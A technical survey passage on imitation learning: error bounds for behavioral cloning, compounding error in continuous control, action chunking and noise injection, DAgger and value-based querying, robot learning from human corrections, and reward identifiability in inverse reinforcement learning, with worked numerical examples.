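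A learner that drives perfectly except on the one drive in a hundred that takes place in snow has the same 1 percent error rate as a learner that slips at random on 1 percent of all steps. In runs of 100 steps, the random slips affect 63 percent of runs, but they are easy to detect. The slipping policy gives a perfect recording a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, so a policy that never slips makes ten such recordings about 23,000 times more likely. The failure in snow is harder to detect, because ten recordings will probably include no snow, but it affects only 1 percent of runs. The older bound describes a learner whose mistakes are as hard to detect as the failure in snow and as widespread as the random slips, but no such learner exists.

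The proof makes this precise by comparing whole runs instead of single steps. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between the probabilities P and Q that two policies give to each trajectory τ:

D² = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

This is 0 if the policies produce the same distribution of trajectories and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. The argument has four steps:

1. The transitions contribute the same factors to a trajectory's probability under every policy. Minimizing log loss therefore finds the policy in Π under which the recorded trajectories are most likely, even though the learner doesn't know the transitions. A standard result about maximum likelihood then gives D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.
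2. Let q be the chance that the learner and the teacher would disagree at least once during a run. For a deterministic teacher, q is at most 4D².
3. It makes no difference to q whether the learner or the teacher is in control, because their runs coincide until the first disagreement. In Ross and Bagnell's argument, the move from the teacher's states to the learner's is where errors multiply. Here it costs nothing.
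4. A run without a disagreement earns what the teacher would have earned, and a run with one loses at most R. Regret is therefore at most Rq, which is at most 4RD².

The result still depends on the size of the policy class, and that can bring the horizon back. A policy may use the same parameters at every step, or it may have separate parameters for each step. With separate parameters, log|Π| itself grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues give the order of the regret in each case, where Πₜ is the set of choices available for step t:

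| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R, whatever the horizon | R log\|Π\| / n | TR log(max \|Πₜ\|) / n |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = T | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log(max \|Πₜ\|) / n |

The three-state world has eight deterministic policies that ignore the time step. With δ = 0.05, a thousand recordings guarantee a regret of at most 4.6 percent of R. If the policy may change at each of 100 steps, there are 8¹⁰⁰ policies, and the same guarantee takes about 37,000 recordings. In this world a single recording is enough, because it contains the right action at every step and a deterministic policy that copies it never enters the ditch. The guarantee requires far more recordings because it also covers worlds where chance determines which states appear in a recording.

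For rewards of up to 1 per step, Foster and colleagues show that no method can improve on the linear growth for every policy class, even with queries to the teacher during training. Such queries can still help when the policy has separate parameters for each step.

### The assumptions that separate the two results

Ross and Bagnell assume only that the learner has some error rate ε in the states the teacher visits, however it was trained. Foster and colleagues assume that the teacher is deterministic, that its policy belongs to the learner's policy class and uses the same parameters at every step, that training comes close to minimizing the log loss, and that the learner acts under the same transitions as the teacher. To remove the dependence on the horizon altogether, they also hold the total reward fixed as runs get longer. This last condition changes the scale of the regret but does not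 make cloning more accurate.

Learning without log loss can achieve the same rate if the class contains only deterministic policies, including the teacher's. A learner that minimizes the number of mistakes will then find a policy that makes none in the recordings. But this approach is more sensitive to imperfect training. If training leaves an error rate of ε per step, the regret can reach the order of RTε, whereas an excess log loss of ε per recording adds only about Rε. Part of this difference arises because the error rate is averaged over steps, while log loss is summed over a whole run. The more practical advantage of log loss is that it also works for teachers that vary their actions.

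It is easy to overlook the assumption that the transitions stay the same after training. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) notes that if they change, even unlimited recordings guarantee nothing. Suppose that after training, a gust of wind sometimes blows the learner from the goal into the ditch. The learner can then reach a state that the recordings never covered, even though it made no mistake.

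The proposed remedy is to let the learner stop. It receives the usual recordings, plus recordings of the teacher in the new environment that show states but not actions. When it acts, it compares its policy with a small set of others that fit the original recordings equally well, and stops at the first state where any of them disagrees. In the ditch, "forward" and "side" both fit the recordings, so a learner with both kinds of policy in its set would stop there. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the horizon as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded. The guarantee covers only the steps before the learner stops, so there must be a safe way to end the run.

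### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on tasks whose length they could change. In Walker2d, a simulated figure walks to the right by moving its joints, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The teachers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and made deterministic by having them always take the most likely action or, in Walker2d, the average one. Each learner started from new random weights but had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's policy exactly.

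Runs lasted from 50 to 500 steps, and the experimenters scaled rewards so that the teacher always averaged 1. For a given number of recordings, regret in Walker2d was about the same at every run length. In Beamrider it fell slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer recordings contain more state-action pairs.

In two other tasks, regret rose with the horizon, slightly in a simple driving game and clearly when a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings need a more complex policy and hence a larger policy class. They show that a measure based on the size of the teacher network's weights also grew with the horizon, much more for brackets than for driving. This fits their explanation, but the measure is a rough proxy for complexity and doesn't rule out compounding errors.

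The experiments also suggest a reason to prefer log loss for choosing among trained policies. In Walker2d, learners trained with log loss did about as well as those trained with squared error, the loss Pomerleau used. But log loss on held-out recordings predicted a policy's reward well, while some policies with nearly the same held-out squared error earned very different rewards.

All four tasks favored cloning because the recordings came from artificial teachers whose policies the learners could represent exactly. A learner may not be able to represent a human teacher's policy exactly, and human actions also vary.

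### Teachers that vary their actions

The argument about disagreements fails when the teacher acts at random, because even a perfect copy would often disagree with it without making a mistake. If a teacher goes forward 85 percent of the time, an independent copy makes the same choice only about 75 percent of the time, and matches ten such choices in a row only about 5 percent of the time.

For such teachers, Foster and colleagues compare the trajectory distributions directly. Their bound depends on how much the teacher's random choices affect its reward:

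v = Σₜ E[(V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ))²]

V and Q are the teacher's own value functions, without discounting. A random choice between equally good actions adds nothing to v, and v can never exceed R². Leaving out constants and the dependence on δ, the regret is at most of order

√(v log|Π|/n) + R log(n) log|Π|/n

If the teacher is deterministic, v is 0 and only the second term remains. Otherwise the first term dominates once there are enough recordings, and halving it takes four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for the second term.

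In the worst case, v equals R². If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of recordings needed to reach a given regret then grows with the square of the horizon, even when the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general, even one that can query the teacher.

Many noisy teachers are far from the worst case. Suppose the teacher in the three-state world steps to the side on 1 percent of its steps in start and goal but always climbs out at once, and each action in goal earns 1. Each slip lowers the total reward by about 2, so over 100 steps v is about 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 2², or 4. In the worst case, v is 10,000, which would make the first term of the bound 50 times larger. More generally, if no single action changes the long-run reward by more than a fixed amount, the number of recordings needed grows only linearly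 with the horizon.

### When the class cannot represent the teacher

More data doesn't help if no policy in the class matches the teacher's. This is common in practice, since the teacher may see things that the learner cannot, or developers may train a small network to imitate a large one. If the best policy in the class still makes mistakes on a share ε of steps, a learner that counts mistakes again has regret of order RTε.

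*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes behavioral cloning with log loss, measuring a policy's distance from the teacher by the squared Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions. Even with unlimited recordings, the learned policy's distance can be of order T log W times that of the best policy in the class, where W is the largest factor by which a policy in the class understates the probability of one of the teacher's actions.

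One of their constructions shows why. With convenient numbers filled in, each run has 100 steps and opens with a signal. After a rare signal, which opens 0.1 percent of runs, the teacher goes to the side at every step. After any other signal it always goes forward. The class contains only two policies, and each has one flaw:

| Flaw | Runs with a mistake | Average log loss per run |
|---|---|---|
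| After the rare signal, gives the teacher's action a probability of only 10% at every step | 0.1% | 0.001 × 100 × log 10 ≈ 0.23 |
| After a signal that opens 23% of runs, has a 20% chance of getting the first action wrong | 4.6% | 0.23 × log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.05 |

Cloning picks the policy with the lower log loss, even though that policy makes mistakes in 46 times as many runs as the other. More recordings only make this choice more certain. Log loss adds a penalty for each unlikely action, although a run with 100 of them is no more ruined than a run with one. The longer the run, the more the loss exaggerates a rare failure relative to a common one.

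If a policy gives one of the teacher's actions a probability of zero, a single recorded instance of that action makes the loss infinite, so the exaggeration has no limit. Developers who train a small model to imitate a large one can avoid this if they have the large model's probabilities as well as its actions. Rohatgi and colleagues mix some of the teacher's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm, which removes the dependence on W but leaves the factor of T.

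Changing the loss function doesn't remove that factor either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits each step with its own loss must do worse than the best policy by a factor of order T for some teachers and policy classes. In the proof's example, however, the best policy's distance from the teacher is only 2⁻ᵀ. For 100 steps this is about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The proof rules out a better general guarantee but is weak evidence of harm in practice. The construction with signals is more worrying, because the harm is large and the loss is the one developers use.

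The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, can avoid this growth with the horizon by scoring whole recordings. It compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each recording and limits how much any one recording can count. The policy it selects stays within a constant factor of the best policy's distance from the teacher, whatever the horizon. But selecting it requires finding the policy whose worst comparison with any other policy in the class is as good as possible, which is impractical for large networks.

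Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or to anything that grows more slowly than every power of T, even for a simple family of sequence models. Their proof does not rule out a factor such as √T. When there are only two actions, they can reduce the factor to T/K by fitting the steps in each block of K jointly, but the computation grows steeply with K.

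These limits apply to learners that have to represent the teacher's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) instead has the learner represent the teacher's value function, which can be simpler than the policy, and query the teacher during training. In simulated control tasks with learner networks of different widths, this method's advantage over cloning was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the teacher's.

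## Keeping the learner near states the teacher has shown

The guarantees for behavioral cloning depend on how often the learner's action differs from the teacher's. This measure suits actions chosen from a short list, such as "forward" and "side". But a steering angle or motor torque can take any value in a range, so the learner's estimate will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a teacher whose action varies gradually with a single number between 0 and 1. From n recorded points, a learner can estimate the action to within about 1/n, but in the worst case it never matches the teacher exactly, however large n is. Its performance then depends on whether these small errors stay small once it acts on its own.

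### Exponential growth in a stable system

A system is exponentially stable if the effects of any disturbance fade at a steady rate. Suppose two runs of the same system start a distance d₁ apart, and their actions at step k differ by eₖ. After t steps, the distance between them satisfies

dₜ₊₁ ≤ Cρᵗ d₁ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ eₖ

for some C of at least 1 and some ρ below 1. If ρ is 0.9, an error from 44 steps ago counts about a hundredth as much as a fresh one.

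One might expect a learner's errors to fade in such a system too, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can grow exponentially instead. In their tasks, the system is stable both when left alone and when the teacher controls it, and the teacher's policy is smooth and deterministic. The learner doesn't know the transitions. It has to return a simple policy, meaning a smooth one that depends only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Some methods can bring the error on the teacher's states down to a small ε throughout this family of tasks. Yet for every method there is a task in the family where the learner's error, once it acts, is at least of order

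min(1.05ᵀ ε, c)

where T is the horizon and c is a constant that depends on how smooth the policy has to be. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem restricts the policy and not the way the learner finds it, so it also covers inverse RL and methods that receive rewards, provided they have no further access to the environment or the teacher.

The proof uses two systems that produce identical recordings. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and the action adds a push to each coordinate. With the constants filled in, they work like this:

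| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x, before any push | 1.25x + 0.375y | −0.9375x + 0.375y |
| Next y, before any push | −0.375x + 0.5y | 0.5y |
| Teacher's push on x | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Teacher's push on y | 0.375x | 0 |

Under its own teacher, each system moves to x = 0 in one step while y halves. If a recording begins at x = 0, then x stays there, and in both systems the learner sees only y halving and a push of −0.375y on x. It can copy that push, but the recordings don't reveal how the teacher responds to x itself. Near zero, any smooth policy responds to x roughly in proportion, with a push of kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies a small drift in x by

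1.25 + k in system A, and k − 0.9375 in system B.

The drift shrinks in system A only if k is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in system B only if k is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. No single value of k shrinks it in both. The best compromise, about −0.16, still lets the drift grow by 9 percent per step, so a drift of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 77 steps. Using either teacher's k in the other system would more than double the drift at every step.

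The drift comes from another part of the task, where half the runs start. The teacher's action there follows a curve that the learner can only estimate, and the estimation error leaves the learner slightly off x = 0.

Both systems are stable when left alone, so doing nothing would be safe. System A is stable because y pulls x back. Copying the teacher's push of −0.375y cancels that pull, but a learner that doesn't copy it has a large error on the recorded runs. A learner that knew the transitions could avoid this problem by considering only policies that stabilize the actual system.

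Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of system A with slightly weaker instability. They trained policies on 8,192 recordings and ran them for up to 32 steps. As an ordinary cloned policy trained, its error on held-out recordings fell while its drift in actual runs grew. Random pushes caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and in the end random pushes did better than every learned policy. The trouble therefore came from the learner's own reactions to its drift, not from the system.

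This is a worst case. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the walking figure also has continuous actions, yet cloning did about as well over 500 steps as over 50. But if the system is unstable when left alone, the worst case is more severe, and the factor can be 2ᵀ. No method that relies on the teacher's ordinary recordings can avoid this, even if its policy is random, changes abruptly or depends on the past.

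### Action chunking, diffusion policies and added noise

Many robot policies predict several actions at once and carry them out before checking the state again, which is called action chunking. Its users usually justify it as allowing for slow computation or encouraging planning. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) instead argue that chunking helps because the learner cannot react to its own drift within a chunk, which gives a system that is stable when left alone time to damp that drift.

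A simplified version of the argument shows how long a chunk must be. Suppose acting on a new observation of the state multiplies the drift by at most K, and each step without a new observation multiplies it by ρ < 1. A chunk of ℓ steps then multiplies the drift by at most Kρ^ℓ, which is below 1 if ℓ exceeds log K / log(1/ρ). With ρ = 0.9, a K of 5 requires 16 steps and a K of 10 requires 22. In the full theorem, the required length also grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Beyond that length, the error in actual runs is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, regardless of the horizon.

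The learner doesn't need to know the true transitions for this. Its chunks only have to match what some stable combination of policy and transitions would produce, even if those transitions are wrong.

In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift. Zhang and colleagues tested a difficult simulated manipulation task with 100 recordings and varied separately how many actions the policy predicted and how many it executed. Executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate, but predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action did not help as much. The result depended on a low-level controller that keeps the system stable between observations by moving the robot's hand to each commanded position. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without this stability, chunking made performance much worse.

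A diffusion policy starts from random noise and uses a neural network to refine it into an action over several steps. Developers usually choose such policies because people may do the same task in several ways, and a diffusion policy can represent more than one. Simchowitz and colleagues point to another possible benefit, which applies even when the teacher always does the same thing. Suppose the learner in the two-system example flips a coin at every step to choose between the two teachers' values of k. In either system, one value removes the drift and the other multiplies it by about 2.2. After ten steps, the chance that any drift remains is 1 in 1,024. If the loss at each step can be at most 1, an initial drift of 0.001 leads to a loss of at most about 0.002 at any step, averaged over the coin flips.

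The theorem doesn't rule out this policy because its randomness depends on the state. The two pushes are far apart when the drift is large and coincide when it is zero. In the simulations, diffusion policies drifted less than ordinary cloned ones, and adding chunks helped further. Simchowitz and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence because the better results don't show that a trained diffusion policy randomizes in this way.

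Neither remedy changes the recordings, so neither can remove the 2ᵀ worst case in unstable systems, but adding noise while the teacher acts can. In the two-system example, a nudge that moves x to 0.1 (with y at zero) would immediately distinguish the two teachers, because teacher A would respond with a push of −0.125 and teacher B with a push of about +0.094.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure is short:

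1. Record some runs of the teacher as usual.
2. In the remaining runs, add a random disturbance of size up to σ to each action before the system carries it out.
3. Record the action the teacher intended, without the disturbance.
4. Train a policy on all the recordings together by behavioral cloning.

The noise enters the system through the actions, as the learner's own errors will, so it spreads the recordings most in the directions where the system most amplifies such errors. The learner most needs examples in those directions. If the teacher stabilizes the system and the policies and transitions are smooth, the squared error in actual runs is at most of order T/σ² times the error on the mixed recordings, so it grows at most linearly with the horizon T instead of exponentially.

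Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one was catastrophic in HalfCheetah at a noise level where recording the intended action gave good results. Runs without noise are also necessary, because noise shifts the teacher away from its usual path. Zhang and colleagues construct two teachers that can be distinguished from a single noise-free recording but almost never from noisy ones, so a learner with only noisy recordings is left with an error of order σ⁴ however it processes them. With both kinds of run, the noise can be fairly large, and larger noise worked better up to a point.

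In HalfCheetah, the procedure did about as well as methods that return to the teacher repeatedly, even though it collected all its data before training. The teachers in these experiments were trained networks in simulation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for robots doing very dexterous work.

### Asking the teacher about the learner's own states

Noise shows the learner states near the teacher's path. A more direct approach is to let the learner act and ask the teacher what it should have done. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

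1. Record the teacher and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these state-action pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the three-state world, the learner's first mistake takes it to the ditch. The teacher labels that state "forward", and the next policy moves forward out of the ditch. The teacher can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit.

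The guarantee comes from online learning, where a learner picks a policy in each round and only then finds out how that round scores it. Let ℓᵢ(π) be the rate at which π disagrees with the teacher (or a smoother loss that bounds this rate) in the states that the i-th policy πᵢ visits. A method has "no regret" if, over N rounds,

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) + γ_N

with γ_N shrinking to zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for strongly convex losses. The left side is the average error of the policies, each measured in its own states. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so its error in its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the data.

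The earlier bound uTε uses this error rate, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher then takes over. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the total cost of DAgger's best policy exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε_N plus a constant. The guarantee is useful only if mistakes are recoverable. If u stays small, as in the three-state world, the extra cost grows linearly with the horizon, but if a single mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one for cloning. The rounds also don't help much if no policy in the class does well on all the collected states, because ε_N is then large.

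The original DAgger experiments used video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human steered around a track floating in space, and the learner's steering was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image. More laps of human driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. The policy from an earlier method, which mixed policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

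In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario right against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policy learned to free itself and covered about 3,000 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300. In a handwriting task, where each predicted letter helped predict the next, the gain was smaller, from 83.6 percent accuracy with cloning to 85.5 percent with DAgger.

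### When queries help

These experiments seem to conflict with the finding that queries bring no general gain if the learner's policy class contains the teacher's policy. For a deterministic teacher, Foster and colleagues bound DAgger's regret after n rounds at order uT log|Π|/n, compared with the earlier R log|Π|/n for cloning with log loss, where R is a run's largest total reward. The bounds match if u is 1 and every step can earn a reward of 1. If a run earns only a single reward for success, DAgger's bound can still grow with the horizon. The comparison removes the old theoretical reason to expect DAgger to do better, but it doesn't show that DAgger does worse, since both are upper bounds.

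The conflict disappears once we account for the assumptions. A linear function of a tiny image can hardly reproduce a person's steering, and the Mario player lacked some of the information its teacher had, so probably neither policy class contained the teacher's policy. Foster and colleagues themselves expect queries to help in practice, and they give easier representation as one possible reason.

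Viano and colleagues (July 2026) turn that reason into an algorithm. A policy has to reproduce every choice the teacher makes, including arbitrary ones between equally good actions. With two equally good actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies the teacher might follow, but they can all share one value function. Their algorithm, OVI, requires only that the learner's class of candidate value functions contains the teacher's. It starts from an identity for the gap between the teacher's expected total reward and the learner's:

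gap = Σₜ E[ Σ_a (π_T(a | sₜ) − π(a | sₜ)) Q_T(sₜ, a) ]

Here π_T and Q_T are the teacher's policy and Q-function, and the expectation is over states that the learner's policy π reaches. The learner doesn't know Q_T, so it makes the gap small for every candidate Q-function in its class. For each step t of the task, in order, OVI does the following:

1. It runs the policies already learned for the earlier steps and asks the teacher for an action in each state they reach at step t.
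2. It starts with a policy for step t that picks every action with equal probability.
3. It finds the candidate Q-function that gives the teacher's actions the largest advantage over the current policy's.
4. It makes each action more likely in proportion to exp(ηQ), where η is a small step size, and returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, it averages the policies from all of them and moves on to step t + 1.

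Fixing the earlier policies first keeps the distribution of states from shifting while the learner works on step t. Bringing the gap below ε takes on the order of T⁵R⁴ log|𝒬|/ε⁴ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where 𝒬 is the class of candidate Q-functions. This expression doesn't include the size of the policy class, but it grows much faster with the horizon than cloning's does, and halving ε takes 16 times as many queries. A variant reduces the number of queries to order T³R² log|𝒬|/ε², but not the number of runs.

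Viano and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, the number of recordings needed to learn from recordings alone can grow in proportion to the number of states, even in tasks with two steps and two candidate value functions. This is because two first actions can be equally valuable. If the teacher always takes one, a learner guided by values may take the other and reach a state that no recording covers. With a query there, the learner could find out what to do next.

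The experiments with OVI used four small simulated control tasks. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two hidden layers of between 2 and 64 units each. Cloning received ten recordings, while DAgger and OVI each had ten rounds of queries. Results were averaged over 50 repetitions. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still did well with two units per layer. An earlier value-based method that used only recordings also got worse faster than OVI.

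DAgger's decline shows that queries alone don't make up for a small network. The advantage came from combining queries with value functions. The experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, so they support the idea more than the exact guarantee. They also fit Foster and colleagues' result, since cloning did well when the learner's network was as large as the teacher's.

### Corrections on a working robot

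In DAgger, the teacher judges states without controlling the robot, which is awkward for a person who normally steers by watching the robot respond. A common alternative in robotics is to let the robot work and have a person take over when it goes wrong. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained partly on such corrections and on the robot's own attempts. The system is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its first training stage used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots.

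For each new task, the developers first train the policy on demonstrations. The robot then practices, sometimes with an operator who can take over by teleoperation, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The developers use its predictions to mark each recorded action as good or bad, depending on whether it left the robot better off than expected. They then train the policy on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. When they deploy the robot, they set that input to "good".

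Amin and colleagues treat every human correction as good, but they do not rely on corrections alone. Taking over from the robot disrupts its run, even expert operators vary in the quality of their corrections, and a correction can't easily teach subtler qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself.

Training on this experience more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut their failure rates by at least half. For espresso, success meant finishing a double shot within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The robot also worked without interruption for 13 hours making espresso drinks and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These gains combine the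 effects of corrections and practice, and the practice relied on success and failure labels, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

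## Which rewards would make the teacher's behavior optimal

In the methods so far, the learner learns what to do in each state. In inverse RL, it instead looks for a reward under which the observed behavior is optimal. The set of all such rewards is called the feasible reward set.

### A test for candidate rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell begin with the easiest case. The learner knows the transitions and the teacher's whole policy, the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, and the reward r(s) depends only on the state. Let a₁ stand for the teacher's action in every state. P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and Pₐ is the same matrix for another action a. The test then follows from the Bellman equations:

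1. The values of the teacher's policy satisfy V = r + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The policy is optimal if and only if no other action has a higher Q-value in any state. All actions in a state earn the same r(s), so only the value of the next state matters, and the requirement is P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state.
3. Substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

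Each row of (I − γP₁)⁻¹ lists the teacher's expected discounted visits to every state from one starting point. In the three-state world, where the teacher always goes forward, the rows are:

| Starting from | Visits to start | Visits to goal | Visits to ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| goal | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| ditch | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1 |

Let x, y and z be the rewards in start, goal and ditch. In both start and goal, "forward" leads to goal and "side" leads to the ditch, so the test requires 10y ≥ 0.9x + 8.1y + z. In the ditch, "forward" leads to start and "side" stays put, so it requires x + 9y ≥ 0.9x + 8.1y + z. These simplify to

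1.9y ≥ 0.9x + z and 0.1x + 0.9y ≥ z

The zero reward is feasible here, as in every environment, and so is any reward that is the same in all states. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward. The feasible set is also large. If we draw x, y and z independently from the same normal distribution, about 41 percent of the draws give a feasible reward.

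### When the recordings leave out a state

The test assumes that the learner knows what the teacher would do in the ditch, but the recordings never show it. A reward explains the recordings if going forward is optimal in start and goal, whatever the best action in the ditch turns out to be. If the best action there is to climb out, the condition is 1.9y ≥ 0.9x + z, as before. If it is to stay, the ditch is worth 10z and the goal 10y, so the condition is y ≥ z. The ditch is worth the larger of the two amounts, so both conditions must hold:

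y ≥ z and 1.9y ≥ 0.9x + z

About 42 percent of random draws satisfy these, barely more than before, but the few extra rewards can still lead to bad behavior. The rewards (x, y, z) = (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.95) both explain the recordings. With 0.95 in the ditch, staying there earns 9.5, while climbing out earns 0.95 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.05. A learner that planned with this reward would act like the teacher until its first slip and then stay in the ditch forever. Knowing the full policy would rule this reward out, because the reward violates 0.1x + 0.9y ≥ z.

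The learner now has a reward and a model of the transitions, but no more evidence about the ditch than if it had cloned the teacher's policy.

### Picking one reward by margin and sparsity

To choose from the feasible set, Ng and Russell use two rules of thumb, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. The reward should make the teacher's action clearly better than the next best one, and it should be zero in most states. The resulting problem is to maximize

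Σ_s min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r](s) − λ Σ_s |r(s)|

subject to the test above and to |r(s)| ≤ r_max in every state. Without that limit on size, doubling the reward would double the margin, and there would be no best answer. λ sets how strongly the problem favors small rewards. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly.

In the three-state world there is only one alternative action, and the margins in the three states add up to −1.7x + 4.7y − 3z. With r_max = 1, the answer depends on λ as follows:

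| λ | Reward in start | Reward in goal | Reward in ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.7 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.7 to 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 to 4.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For λ between 3 and 4.7, the program returns this world's actual reward. But nothing in the demonstrations favors that range. A teacher that only wants to avoid the ditch, with reward (0, 0, −1), follows the same policy, and the program doesn't return that reward for any λ. The program finds a simple reward that fits the demonstrations, which is useful for producing good behavior but is weak evidence about what the teacher wants.

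Ng and Russell also give a version for a learner that has only recordings. It builds the reward from features, r(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + …, and compares whole policies instead of single actions:

1. Estimate the teacher's feature expectations from the recordings. For any choice of weights α, the teacher's return is then a weighted sum of these.
2. Start a list of comparison policies with one random policy.
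3. Find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximize the teacher's total lead over the policies on the list.
4. Compute the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the list and return to step 3.
5. Stop after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the features mark the three states and the random policy happens to step to the side every time. In discounted counts, it visits start once and the ditch 9 times, while the teacher visits start once and goal 9 times. The teacher's discounted total reward is therefore higher by 9y − 9z, so the learner sets y to 1 and z to −1. The best policy for that reward is to go forward everywhere, whatever x is. The learner now matches the teacher, and further rounds give no information about x. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step. Two later methods, maximum entropy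 and Bayesian inverse RL, choose among rewards by modeling the teacher's noise.

### Three ways to change a reward without changing the behavior

The inequalities describe one small world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the remaining ambiguity more generally. It lets the reward r(s, a, s′) depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state, and defines transformations of the reward that the behavior of a given kind of teacher cannot reveal.

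Potential shaping uses any function Φ of the state and adds its discounted change:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the original reward is 1 per step in goal, and Φ is 10 in goal and 0 elsewhere, the new reward is 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 for moving from start to goal, 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying in goal, and 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 for leaving it. The reward for being in the goal has become a reward for arriving and a penalty for leaving. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

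Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. Suppose a wind made "forward" from start reach goal 80 percent of the time and the ditch 20 percent. Adding 1 for landing in goal and subtracting 4 for landing in the ditch changes the expected reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so it doesn't affect the teacher's behavior. A transition that never happens can have any reward.

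An optimality-preserving transformation allows much more. Pick any new value ψ(s) for each state. The new reward then has to satisfy

E[r′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] = ψ(s) if a was optimal in s, and < ψ(s) if it was not

With ψ set to 0 everywhere, going forward must earn exactly 0 and stepping to the side can earn any negative amount. For example, stepping to the side might earn −0.01 in start and in the ditch but −100 in goal. Under this reward, the teacher earns nothing for reaching the goal and goes forward only because stepping to the side earns less.

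### What each kind of teacher reveals

Skalse and Abate prove which of these changes each behavioral model leaves open when the learner knows the policy, the transitions and the discount exactly:

| Teacher | The policy fixes the reward up to | What the learner can work out for this environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with known noise σ | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states | The ranking of all policies |
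| Optimal, and sometimes takes every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | All optimal policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest |
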